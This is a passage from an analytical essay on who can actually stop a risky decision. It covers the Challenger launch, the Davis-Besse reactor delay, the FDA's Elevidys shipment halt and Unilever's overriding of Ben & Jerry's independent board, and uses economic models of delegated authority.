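NASA certified each flight at four levels. Contractors such as Thiokol first declared in writing that their equipment was ready. Project managers at NASA's regional centres certified next, followed by the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, and finally Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama was responsible for the boosters. Lawrence Mulloy ran the booster project there and reported to Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle work.

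The dispute was about the rubber O-rings that kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between each booster's segments. At ignition the joints opened slightly, and the rings had to move to close the gap within a fraction of a second. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, argued that cold would make the rubber harder and slower to move. He compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. His main evidence came from a launch in January 1985, when by Thiokol's calculation the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any flight. Gas had blown past the first ring on both boosters and turned the grease between the first and second rings coal-black. The forecast for Challenger's launch time was about 26°F (−3°C).

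Gas had also blown past a ring on a flight in October 1985, when it was 75°F, which weakened the evidence because cold could not be the only cause. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had left much more soot. Others on the line asked him to quantify the danger, but he could not. He had been trying since October to get data on how well cold rubber springs back.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, still recommended waiting until the O-rings reached at least 53°F. Mulloy then asked Joe Kilminster, the vice-president who signed Thiokol's flight-readiness papers, and Kilminster also declined to recommend a launch. Thiokol could formally only advise, but George Hardy, a senior engineering official at Marshall, said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so at that moment the company had an effective veto.

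Hardy also said he was "appalled", though he later explained that he meant Thiokol's reading of some of the data. Mulloy argued that the second ring would seal if the first did not. He also objected to a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, saying it might keep the shuttle from flying until April. Earlier that evening Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon, but it now advised a minimum temperature with no end date, which Mulloy treated as a stop of several months. He was probably exaggerating, since only a few days before, forecasters had expected temperatures in the mid-sixties. But a manager will resist a stop more strongly if he thinks it will last for months.

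Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer, and Thiokol muted the line for about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said a management decision was necessary. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly brought out photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. The managers had one new argument, from tests in which O-rings had sealed even with large pieces cut out of them. Then, by Boisjoly's account, Mason asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, made the decision. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching.

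When Thiokol came back on the line, Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening, Thiokol was instead trying to prove that the motor would not work, and it could not. Nobody wrote down or announced the new rule, but once stopping a launch required proof of danger rather than launching requiring proof of safety, inconclusive evidence was no longer enough to stop it.

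NASA had a similar exchange the next morning with Rockwell, which built the orbiter, the winged part of the shuttle. Rockwell's representative told NASA that the company could not assure that it was safe to fly with so much ice on the launch pad. Aldrich did not take this as a refusal. The Rogers Commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous, but thought NASA appeared to want proof that the launch was unsafe.

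Aldrich and Moore, who had formal authority over the launch, did not hear of Thiokol's objection before the launch. Reinartz confirmed that he had decided not to refer it to Aldrich. He and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11.30 that night about the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that he would not have launched had he known. That was easy to say after the accident, but Reinartz's decision did deny Thomas, Aldrich and Moore the chance to object before the launch.

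### What Thiokol stood to lose

Thiokol had been the only supplier of shuttle motors since 1973. At the time of the accident, NASA was negotiating to buy another 120 to 180, according to GAO's *NASA's Procurement of Solid Rocket Booster Motors* (1986), a review by Congress's auditors. On 21 January, six days before the teleconference, NASA had formally announced that it wanted a second supplier. The threat to Thiokol was not immediate, because NASA proposed to reserve at least half of the following order for the company.

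The Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast* (1986) reported that analysts put Thiokol's revenue from NASA at $300 million to $400 million a year. A NASA official told the newspaper that the prospect of competition displeased Thiokol and had helped lower its asking price. Boisjoly later wrote that it was common knowledge inside Thiokol that the company was negotiating a lower price to remain the sole supplier. A company spokesman replied that a competitor would need at least five years to take any business away, and that Thiokol would have the contract as long as the shuttle flew.

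The penalty for a disaster was small beside these sums. NASA could cut Thiokol's fee by $10 million if its motors caused the loss of a crew or shuttle, provided NASA could show that the design had failed to meet the specifications. GAO's *Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988) found that Thiokol accepted this cut voluntarily, on condition that NASA did not formally hold it responsible. Thiokol also did the redesign work, estimated at $505 million, at cost. The maximum fee under the renegotiated contract still rose from $84.4 million to $86 million, because there was more work to do. Thiokol's managers could not have known beforehand that a disaster would cost the company so little. NASA's lawyers recognised that Thiokol might claim in court that NASA had used "economic duress" to obtain the recommendation to launch.

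### Authority on loan

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why someone with no right to decide may still control a decision. A superior can always reverse a subordinate, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart. In the model, there is a probability E that she learns what each option is worth, and a probability e that he does. She chooses the option she prefers if she is informed, but approves his proposal if only he is informed, because she would probably do worse by choosing blindly. He therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. If e is 0.9, raising E from 0.2 to 0.7 reduces that probability from 72 to 27 per cent.

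Marshall normally relied on Thiokol's knowledge of its own motors, but on 27 January Mulloy and Hardy trusted their own reading of the data. In the model, the informed superior is right about the options. Marshall's managers only believed they were right, but that belief was enough to reduce Thiokol's real authority.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) assert in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that nobody inside an organisation can delegate decision rights by contract, because the boss can always overturn the resulting decision. The boss in effect lends authority to a subordinate and can take it back. She lets him keep it only while their continuing relationship is worth more to her than overruling him would be.

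A simplified version of the condition is easy to derive. Let v be what the superior gains in each period from being trusted, for example because subordinates report problems early when they expect her to listen. Let δ be her discount factor, as in McGillivray and Smith's model of leaders. If she overrules a subordinate, she gains G at once and loses v in every later period. The lost trust is worth δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to δv/(1 − δ). She therefore honours the loan only if

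G ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × v

With δ = 0.9 and v = 1, the limit is 9, so she will respect a stop that loses her 5 and overrule one that loses her 10. If she expects to leave soon, or badly needs a success this year, her δ may be only 0.8. The limit then falls to 4, and she will also overrule the stop that loses her 5.

A superior who has respected fifty stops, each with a loss of 5, has shown only that she will accept losses of up to 5. If she overrules the fifty-first, which would mean a loss of 10, she hasn't changed her mind or become less honest, because her record was not evidence of how she would treat a loss that large. Aghion and Tirole describe the same pattern as a deliberate policy, in which a superior builds a reputation for leaving minor matters alone and intervening in important ones.

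NASA had a good record of accepting short delays. At 12.36 p.m. on 27 January it had called off that day's launch because of crosswinds, which delayed the flight by about a day. Thiokol's engineers could infer very little from this about how NASA would receive a rule that might ground the shuttle until spring.

A long halt is not necessarily a useful precedent, though, because NASA also halted flights for long periods over faults it considered dangerous. G is the superior's net gain from overruling a stop, after subtracting the harm she thinks the stop prevents, so it may be below zero for a halt of several months over a fault that everyone fears. The useful precedents are stops that the superior thought expensive and unnecessary but accepted anyway, and few organisations will have many of them.

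At Thiokol, Mason took back the authority that Lund had been lent. Lund had formulated the company's recommendation as its chief engineer. Mason told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and that was enough to turn the recommendation into a decision for four managers. Boisjoly did not dispute their right to make it. He testified that management may take an engineer's advice and then decide, and that he had done all he could.

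### Pressure or accepted practice?

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice not to launch at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also held that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident.

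The sociologist Diane Vaughan was looking for an organisation that had broken its own rules, and the Commission's report at first seemed to her to describe "amoral, calculating managers", as she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025). But in the National Archives she found people who had followed NASA's procedures closely. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) argued that the launch resulted from accepted practice. Engineers and managers had found eroded O-rings after earlier flights, judged the damage tolerable, flown again and returned safely. Each safe return made the next case of damage look normal, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

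Vaughan treats production pressure as part of the culture everyone worked in, not as a threat that made people act against their judgement. In *System Effects*, she says that NASA always stopped flying to fix a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but would not hold up the schedule to study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to be tolerating. She also holds that nobody hid the O-ring problem. Senior officials depended on the project groups for their information, so the same reassuring judgement passed upward through each review.

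The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) supports Vaughan, and adds that NASA sometimes stood down for months over problems it recognised as serious. But her CV lists her as the author of the relevant chapter, so it is not independent confirmation. The Commission's own evidence is better support. NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches after O-ring damage in 1985, and Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row. Boisjoly himself had been willing to keep flying within the range of past experience. Mulloy's argument on the telephone was essentially one that NASA had written down in 1982.

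Accepted practice explains less well why Thiokol changed its advice. The contractor customarily had to prove that it was ready, so a refusal from Lund, its vice-president for engineering, should have been enough to stop the launch. Lund told the Commission that he had never before had such a response from Marshall. Vaughan can answer that NASA also customarily expected engineers to support their arguments with numbers, which Boisjoly lacked. That is a good explanation of why Marshall rejected his argument, but not of why Thiokol's managers abandoned it after Hardy had said he would accept a refusal.

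The case for commercial pressure also has gaps. It rests largely on the timing of the contract talks, and none of the participants the Commission quotes on the caucus recalled anyone mentioning the contract. Mason said Marshall's remarks made little difference to him. Thiokol's managers also had good reason to expect an explosion to hurt the company more than a delay would, so concern for the business favoured launching only if they thought an explosion unlikely.

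Years of safe flights with damaged rings had given them that belief. In the model of removal costs, accepted practice had lowered h, the harm that managers thought a stop would prevent, until a customer's displeasure could outweigh it. Pressure is still the better explanation of the reversal itself, because the managers learned little new about the O-rings in that half-hour but had just learned a good deal about what Marshall wanted.

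### What happened to the objectors, and to NASA

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had argued for delay while his colleagues conferred in Utah and again afterwards. He told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry, and they replied that it was not his concern. After the accident, McDonald alerted the Commission to the teleconference, and Boisjoly gave it his internal memos.

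Thiokol demoted McDonald, but after members of Congress threatened the company's future NASA contracts, it reinstated him and put him in charge of redesigning the joint. He stayed until he retired in 2001. Boisjoly was shunned at work, went on sick leave within months and never returned to rocket engineering. He later lectured on engineering ethics, and in 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility. McDonald's career recovered because people who could threaten Thiokol's revenue intervened, and other engineers could hardly count on that.

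At NASA, the managers responsible for the launch decision transferred or retired early. The Commission had asked for a safety office with its own money and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but Vaughan notes that it lacked that authority. She also notes that the safety offices at the regional centres still drew their funds from the activities they were supposed to check.

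In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Vaughan recounts in *NASA Revisited* that engineers asked for satellite images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, and managers turned them down. Columbia broke up on its return, killing another crew of seven. The accident board recommended an independent technical authority that would control technical requirements and every waiver of them, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA gave this role to its chief engineer and later divided it among engineering, safety and medical officials. These officials can appeal a decision as far as NASA's administrator.

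The arrangement was tested in June 2006, when the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle flight because foam might again break away from the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight returned safely. Their authority still depended on the administrator, but their objection had reached him, and he had to overrule it himself, on the record. In 1986 the engineers' objection had not reached the top because Reinartz left it out of a telephone call.

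### The ship's master

International law gives the master (captain) of a merchant ship stronger protection. Regulation V/34-1 of SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, forbids the owner, the charterer, the operating company or anyone else from preventing or restricting any decision that the master professionally judges necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment. Nobody may recall the master's formal authority on these questions. But the owner still chooses who will command the next voyage, so a master who wants to be rehired may hold back from a decision that the law would have protected.

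Two shipwrecks since the rule came into force suggest that some masters do. In October 2011 the container ship Rena ran onto a reef off New Zealand after its officers took shortcuts from the planned course to reach the pilot station by 3 a.m. In 2015 the American cargo ship El Faro sailed into Hurricane Joaquin and sank, killing all 33 people aboard. Its master, Michael Davidson, had stayed close to the direct route to Puerto Rico. He had also emailed the company about taking a longer, safer route home and said he would wait for a reply. A manager authorised it, but managers later testified that he had not needed their permission.

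The owner is not known to have ordered the master to press on in either case, so a timetable and the habit of asking may have been enough. It is harder to say how common this is, because investigators study wrecks, and their reports rarely include a master who turns away from a storm and arrives a day late.

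## Two regulators: the Davis-Besse reactor in 2001 and the gene therapy Elevidys in 2025

A company cannot dismiss the government regulator who halts its business, but it supplies much of the evidence the regulator uses, and it can complain to the politicians who appoint and remove regulators. In 2001 the owner of Ohio's Davis-Besse reactor talked its regulator out of a shutdown order. In 2025 the official behind a halt to the gene therapy Elevidys lost his job within two weeks, a day after his agency lifted most of the halt.

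### Cracks in the reactor lid

In 2001 FirstEnergy owned Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station on Lake Erie. Water under high pressure cools the fuel inside the reactor vessel, which has a steel lid six inches thick. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, pass through the lid and guide the control rods that regulate the nuclear reaction. In early 2001 operators of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around the circumference of some of that plant's nozzles. If such a crack went all the way round, the pressure could force the nozzle out of the lid and let the cooling water escape. If the emergency systems also failed, the fuel could melt.

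In August 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, sent a bulletin to the operators of the 69 reactors of this general type. It asked the operators of the 12 most at risk to inspect the nozzles, which meant shutting the plant, by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The NRC's Inspector General (2002) found in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* that staff had chosen the date for convenience, to give plants five months to book scarce equipment and crews. The report quotes an engineer who saw "no magical technical basis" for the date.

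By mid-November Davis-Besse was the only one of the 12 without an agreed date. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for 30 March 2002. It told the NRC that an extra shutdown would be expensive, might reduce winter electricity supplies in north-western Ohio and would expose inspectors to more radiation. It also argued that earlier inspections gave reasonable assurance of safety, but the photographs it submitted were too poor to convince the NRC's staff. All six other operating reactors from the same manufacturer had cracks, and in three of them some cracks ran around the nozzle.

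### An order drafted and dropped

The director of the NRC's reactor office had authority to sign shutdown orders. On 16 November he sent his superior a draft order requiring Davis-Besse to close by 31 December and stay closed until its nozzles were inspected. In his covering memo, he called it "unacceptable" to run the plant beyond that date without an inspection. The agency's lawyers had no legal objection. The five commissioners who head the NRC received the draft on 21 November, with notice that the director could issue it after five working days.

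The commissioners' assistants asked why the plant would be more dangerous on 5 January than on 31 December. The staff had no good answer, since they had picked the date for practical reasons. The Inspector General thought the staff focused so much on defending the date that they lost sight of their own finding that nobody could vouch for the plant's safety without an inspection. Any deadline is open to the same question, because danger seldom increases sharply from one day to the next.

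Around 27 November the director had a manager call FirstEnergy's president to say the order was with the commissioners and ask what the company could offer instead. That afternoon FirstEnergy offered to shut down on 16 February, six weeks earlier than planned, and inspect every nozzle. Until then it would run the reactor 7°F cooler, keep backup safety systems available and dedicate an operator to responding to a leak. It said it could not get replacement fuel before 16 February.

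After a public meeting on 28 November, between 12 and 16 NRC staff debated the offer for several hours. An associate director first asked them to choose between the offer and the order, and three voted for the order. The associate director then asked whether they expected a nozzle failure or other serious accident before 16 February, and nobody thought one likely. The draft order was based on the fact that the NRC lacked assurance that the plant was safe, but the second vote required sceptics to predict an accident within a few weeks. Thiokol's engineers had faced a similar reversal of the burden of proof in 1986.

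The director asked the three dissenters whether they could accept the result, and they told him they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal dissent. He dropped the order on 29 November, the first day he could have issued it. No commissioner had moved to block him by then. The next day, staff told the commissioners' assistants that the arrangement did not explicitly meet four of the five safety principles in the guidance they were using, but that the plant could run safely until February.

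Some of the concessions were worth little. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) quotes an NRC official who called them "window dressing", since lowering the temperature by seven degrees for seven weeks would hardly slow a crack. NRC staff valued the dedicated operator, but the NRC learned after accepting the offer that FirstEnergy had planned to give the task to someone with other duties. The two sides later resolved this. The NRC's main gain from its threat was the earlier shutdown date.

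### Waiting for proof of a leak

Davis-Besse's licence already prohibited leaks through the reactor's pressure boundary, which includes the nozzles, and required a complete shutdown within 30 hours if FirstEnergy found one. The company's own evaluation, presented at the public meeting, estimated that one to nine nozzles were leaking. But nobody had seen a leak, and looking for one would have required the shutdown that FirstEnergy was trying to postpone, which GAO called a Catch-22.

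The NRC could have issued an order without proof, because federal rules let it act when it lacks reasonable assurance of safety. But many staff members told the Inspector General that they were unwilling to take enforcement action without absolute proof of a violation, and one senior official said there was a reluctance to go to court over "gray" cases. The fear of litigation was misplaced here. Shortly before the draft reached the commissioners, FirstEnergy's president had told the director that the plant would close voluntarily by the end of December if the NRC's experts remained unconvinced, so the NRC needed only to telephone.

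Plants had often shut down because a licence condition required it, but by 2004 the NRC had used its discretion to order an operating plant to close only once. That was in 1987, when it found control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. A rule that requires a shutdown when a particular fact is observed can work without a brave official, but a company that can delay the inspection can easily defeat it.

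### The cavity, and the argument about the delay

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002 as agreed. In early March workers found a cavity in the lid beside one of the cracked nozzles. It was about 5 inches long, 4 to 5 inches wide and 6 inches deep, the full thickness of the steel. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, and water leaking through the nozzle had corroded the lid over several years. Only a stainless-steel lining, which was not designed to hold the pressure, still held in the coolant. The Inspector General put the lining's thickness at about 3/8 of an inch, and GAO put it at under a third of an inch. GAO also reported that the lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

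It is uncertain how close the reactor came to an accident. In 2004 the NRC preliminarily estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months from the day of the shutdown. If that is right, the lid would have survived until 30 March, the date FirstEnergy originally wanted, but at the low end of the estimate it would have lasted little more than two weeks beyond that.

The Inspector General concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay "in large part" to spare FirstEnergy money. All five commissioners rejected this. Their chairman, Richard Meserve, replied on their behalf that safety came first and that the experts had agreed on the safety question before anyone gave weight to cost. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, pointed out that the bulletin had always allowed a plant to justify a later date, and that the draft was a precaution in case FirstEnergy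 failed to do so. The cracks inspectors found were within the range the staff had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by the corrosion, which nobody at the NRC had known about.

Meserve's defence is strong on the cracks but weaker on the value of inspecting, because an inspection can also find damage that nobody has predicted. The NRC (2004) later argued, correctly, that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same corrosion. But shutting down then would also have prevented nearly seven weeks of operation with a badly corroded lid.

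The NRC had also calculated the risk of waiting. It multiplied the yearly chance that a nozzle would crack and open a leak, 1 in 50, by the chance that such a leak would damage the reactor core, about 1 in 370. That gives a yearly risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500. The NRC put the added risk for the seven weeks at 1 in 200,000, although its own figures give closer to 1 in 140,000.

GAO objected that the guidance generally ruled out a change adding a risk of more than 1 in 100,000 a year. The NRC answered that the yearly rate was only an intermediate step, since nobody had proposed running the plant for a year. That is reasonable for a short exposure, but GAO also cited NRC guidance on relaxing a plant's operating limits, under which an added risk above 1 in 2 million is unacceptable. The NRC's figure was ten times as high. The estimate also left out corrosion, which GAO's consultants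 thought the agency should have anticipated from French experience and published tests.

It is harder to establish whether money decided the matter. The director told the Inspector General that the NRC should consider a company's costs if it could do so safely, and an internal memo of 21 November records that he had discussed the cost of an early shutdown with FirstEnergy's president. GAO found nothing in the files to support or refute a financial motive. The staff had kept no minutes or attendance list for the meeting on 28 November, and the NRC did not send FirstEnergy its reasons until December 2002. Meserve conceded that the staff should have documented the decision sooner. Most likely, the cost to FirstEnergy made the staff look for an acceptable way to wait, and they sincerely believed the one they found was safe.

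The director's explanation doesn't fit either side's version well. He said he had not been ready to issue the order even when he sent it to his superiors, because he thought he lacked a regulatory basis. The Inspector General found no one else who had voiced that doubt, and Meserve wrote that no senior staff member remembered the director raising it. If the director did hold this view, the threat to close Davis-Besse was weaker than FirstEnergy knew.

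Licence and inspection fees from the industry paid for about $546 million of the NRC's $626 million budget in 2004. The fees are compulsory, so they give a single company less leverage than they might appear to. The NRC's dependence on FirstEnergy for information did more harm. The company had told the agency that it had cleaned and examined the lid at earlier shutdowns. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC in the autumn of 2001, and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the director had formal authority, but the company had much of the real authority because it knew the state of the lid.

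### Eleven days in July 2025

Elevidys, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles, mostly in boys. It is given as a single infusion of a modified virus, which carries a gene for a shortened version of the muscle protein that patients lack. In 2025 two teenage boys who could no longer walk died of acute liver injury after receiving it. In June Sarepta stopped supplying it for patients who could no longer walk, but continued supplying it for those who could.

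A third patient, aged 51, died after taking a different Sarepta product in a trial for another form of muscular dystrophy. That product used the same type of virus, and liver failure was again the apparent cause. Sarepta reported the death to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 3 July. Vinay Prasad, a cancer specialist known for criticising the FDA's approval standards, had run the agency's centre for vaccines and gene therapies since May.

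On Friday 18 July the FDA ordered a halt to Sarepta's trials for that other form of the disease. But it only asked the company to voluntarily stop all shipments of Elevidys, which was already on the market, and Sarepta refused. *ELEVIDYS Update* (2025), from the patients' organisation Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, relayed the company's explanation that its data showed no new or changed danger to patients who could walk. The next day, Sarepta Therapeutics (2025) stressed in a letter that the FDA's request was informal and that the third death involved a different product, dose and manufacturing process.

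Sarepta Therapeutics kept up its refusal for one weekend. On the evening of Monday 21 July, it announced that it would pause all American shipments of Elevidys from the close of business on Tuesday. BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys* reported that the company cited the need for a good working relationship with the regulator. Sarepta had reason to honour a request it could legally ignore, because its other products also need FDA approval.

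Prasad's opponents attacked him publicly over the following days. Laura Loomer, an activist close to President Trump, called him a leftist saboteur, and the former Republican senator Rick Santorum accused him of ruining the president's legacy for patients. Opinion pieces in the Wall Street Journal also criticised him. Marty Makary, the head of the FDA, defended him in an interview published on 25 July. The same day, Sarepta and Roche, which has the rights to Elevidys outside the United States, said the drug had not caused the recent death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who had received it.

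On Monday 28 July the FDA announced that it agreed about the boy and recommended that Sarepta resume shipments to patients who could walk. The pause for these patients had lasted six days. Prasad left on Tuesday 29 July. A spokesman said Prasad did not want to be a distraction and wished to spend more time with his family, but News India Times' *Top FDA vaccine regulator under Trump, Vinay Prasad, ousted amid conservative criticism* cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had forced him out.

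Makary was soon trying to get Prasad back, and on 9 August the health department announced that Prasad would return to his post at the FDA's request. Cohrs Zhang noted in *Ousted vaccine regulator Vinay Prasad to return to FDA* (2025) that Loomer had lobbied hard against it.

The wider halt did not resume after Prasad returned. In November 2025 the FDA limited the approved use of Elevidys to patients who can walk and added its most prominent type of warning, about liver injury and liver failure. The FDA had told Sarepta on 18 July that it wanted the narrower approval, so it kept this part of its position through both the restart and Prasad's dismissal.

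### Did politics restart the shipments?

The FDA announced the restart a day before Prasad's removal, so the removal cannot have caused it, but the same pressure could have caused both. Before Prasad left, Brian Skorney, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, told clients that the restart probably came from patient advocacy and "a rebuke of FDA leadership by higher-ups", and that a resignation would not surprise him. BioPharma Dive, which reported the note, added that the FDA itself had mentioned the "important voice" of Duchenne patients, some of whose organisations have financial ties to drug companies. Sarepta was counting on Elevidys for at least $500 million a year.

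Skorney's forecast of a resignation was good, but he inferred it and was not reporting what anyone in the government had said. The evidence of pressure is better for the dismissal. New India Abroad, citing Politico, reported that Trump overruled Makary and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and ordered Prasad's removal on 29 July. Becker's Hospital Review's *Top FDA official resigns* cites a New York Times report that Santorum had lobbied White House officials. AP's *Ousted FDA vaccine chief Vinay Prasad is returning to the agency* names biotech executives and patients' groups among those who urged his removal. But Loomer objected mainly to Prasad's politics, and Prasad had also angered people over Covid vaccines, so Trump might have dismissed him even if he had never been involved with Elevidys.

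There was also a medical case for restarting shipments for patients who could walk. Duchenne keeps destroying muscle while a patient waits, and neither of the two deaths linked to Elevidys was in a patient who could walk. Boys with Duchenne can usually still walk at eight, so if Elevidys had killed the eight-year-old in Brazil, Sarepta could no longer have argued that the fatal risk was confined to patients who could not walk. AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025) reports that Brazilian health authorities took part in the investigation that cleared the drug of causing his death.

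But the boy's death was not one of the three that the FDA cited for its request on 18 July. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* found the reversal puzzling because the FDA's announcement on 28 July did not discuss those three deaths. The third patient had taken a different product, but that does not explain the reversal, because the FDA's statement on 18 July already said so. The FDA had a weak reason either for including patients who could walk in its request or for dropping them ten days later, and the public record does not show which. The restart needs no political explanation if the request was an overreaction. But if the request was sound, the medical evidence published by 28 July was not enough to reverse it, and pressure becomes the more likely cause.

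The halt lasted only for patients who cannot walk. Two deaths had prompted that part of it, and Sarepta had begun it voluntarily before the FDA's request. In the model of removal costs, the deaths greatly increased h, the benefit that the principals expected from stopping, for this group. Even if Prasad were replaced, his successor was therefore unlikely to resume supply to these patients.

### Who may overrule the regulator

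US law gives the two officials different superiors. Under federal regulations, the NRC's commissioners hold the power to suspend a reactor's licence. They have delegated the signing of such orders to the director of the reactor office, so they could have taken the Davis-Besse decision back from him. The company could have challenged an order by demanding a hearing and then going to court. A president has no express power to cancel such an order, but he appoints the commissioners, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* he can probably dismiss them at will.

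The FDA answers more directly to the president. The statutes on medicines give most of the FDA's powers to the health secretary, who delegates them to the agency's commissioner. The commissioner delegates many of them to officials such as Prasad. Each can take back a decision they have delegated, and the president can dismiss the secretary and the commissioner at any time. In 2011 the health secretary Kathleen Sebelius publicly overruled the FDA's commissioner, who wanted to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. In 2013 a federal judge set Sebelius's decision aside as politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. A superior can legally overrule the FDA, but only with adequate reasons.

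That protection did little for the halt on Elevidys because Sarepta had paused voluntarily, so nobody had to revoke an order, give reasons or defend them before a judge. The FDA could have moved to suspend the drug's licence, which would have been slower and open to legal challenge, but harder to undo in a day. At Davis-Besse the NRC also settled for a commitment from the company, and was lucky that FirstEnergy kept to the date.

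The NRC was in a much stronger position once the reactor had stopped. On 13 March 2002, days after the discovery of the cavity, it told FirstEnergy by letter that Davis-Besse could not restart without its approval (NRC 2002). FirstEnergy now had to show that the plant was safe. It replaced the lid and the plant's managers, and the NRC withheld approval until March 2004. By then the shutdown had cost about $640 million, compared with about $60 million for a routine refuelling shutdown. The cavity had made the danger far more obvious, but the NRC also no longer needed anyone to sign an order, since the reactor would stay shut for as long as it did nothing. Sarepta never lost its licence to sell Elevidys to patients who could walk, so it needed only the FDA's agreement to resume shipping.

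## Ben & Jerry's: a protected board whose decision the owner undid

Unlike Vinay Prasad, whom President Trump could dismiss in a day, the independent directors of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's had a contract that barred the company's owner from removing them unless most of them asked for it. In July 2021 they announced an end to sales in Israeli-occupied Palestinian territory. Within a year the owner, the consumer-goods group Unilever, had undone the decision without dismissing any of them. In 2025 a new owner found a way to remove them.

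### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to support progressive causes. When Unilever bought the company for $326 million in 2000, it accepted an unusual division of power, which the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) describe in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats, one of them with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine and chose their own colleagues and successors. Unilever had to remove an independent director if a majority of the independent directors requested it in writing, but it could "not otherwise remove any member" of the board.

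The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for the integrity of the brand. It could block the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways a majority reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever had primary responsibility for finance and operations, and kept every power the agreement did not give the board. It also appointed the chief executive, after consulting directors, and controlled the staff through the chief executive.

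Unilever's lawyer Ronald Soiefer stressed that the directors were permanent, saying, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The directors' lawyers later quoted him in the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which the Ben & Jerry's Foundation published. The agreement protected the directors' seats much better than their decisions, because Unilever kept control of the people and assets needed to carry out those decisions.

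For two decades Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board settled their differences privately. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, and by the board's account Unilever dropped the plan when directors objected. Like NASA's short launch delays, this was weak evidence of how Unilever would treat a much more expensive objection.

### A stop that never took effect

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, including in Israeli settlements. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in the settlements, and in October the company removed the occupied territories from Zinger's licence. He kept selling there, and Fried and Reiter think he had little choice because Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers because of where they live.

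On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board, which could order a stop but did not control the wording of the announcement, complained to NBC that the statement did not reflect its position.

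More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with, or investing in, companies that boycott Israel. At least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever shares. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the total at almost $1 billion. Zinger sued in the United States, and Ben & Jerry's faced two class actions in Israel.

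In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to run the business in Israel and the territories. These included the Hebrew brand names and the right to register Arabic ones, but not the English trademarks. The expiry of his licence no longer mattered, and sales never stopped. The independent directors sued on 5 July, after the transfer had closed.

Unilever had bypassed the directors by using its control over operations and assets. JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott* reports a ruling in a separate lawsuit brought by Unilever's shareholders. Judge Lorna Schofield held that Unilever had not needed to disclose the board's July 2020 resolution, because the company retained operational control over whether the boycott went ahead.

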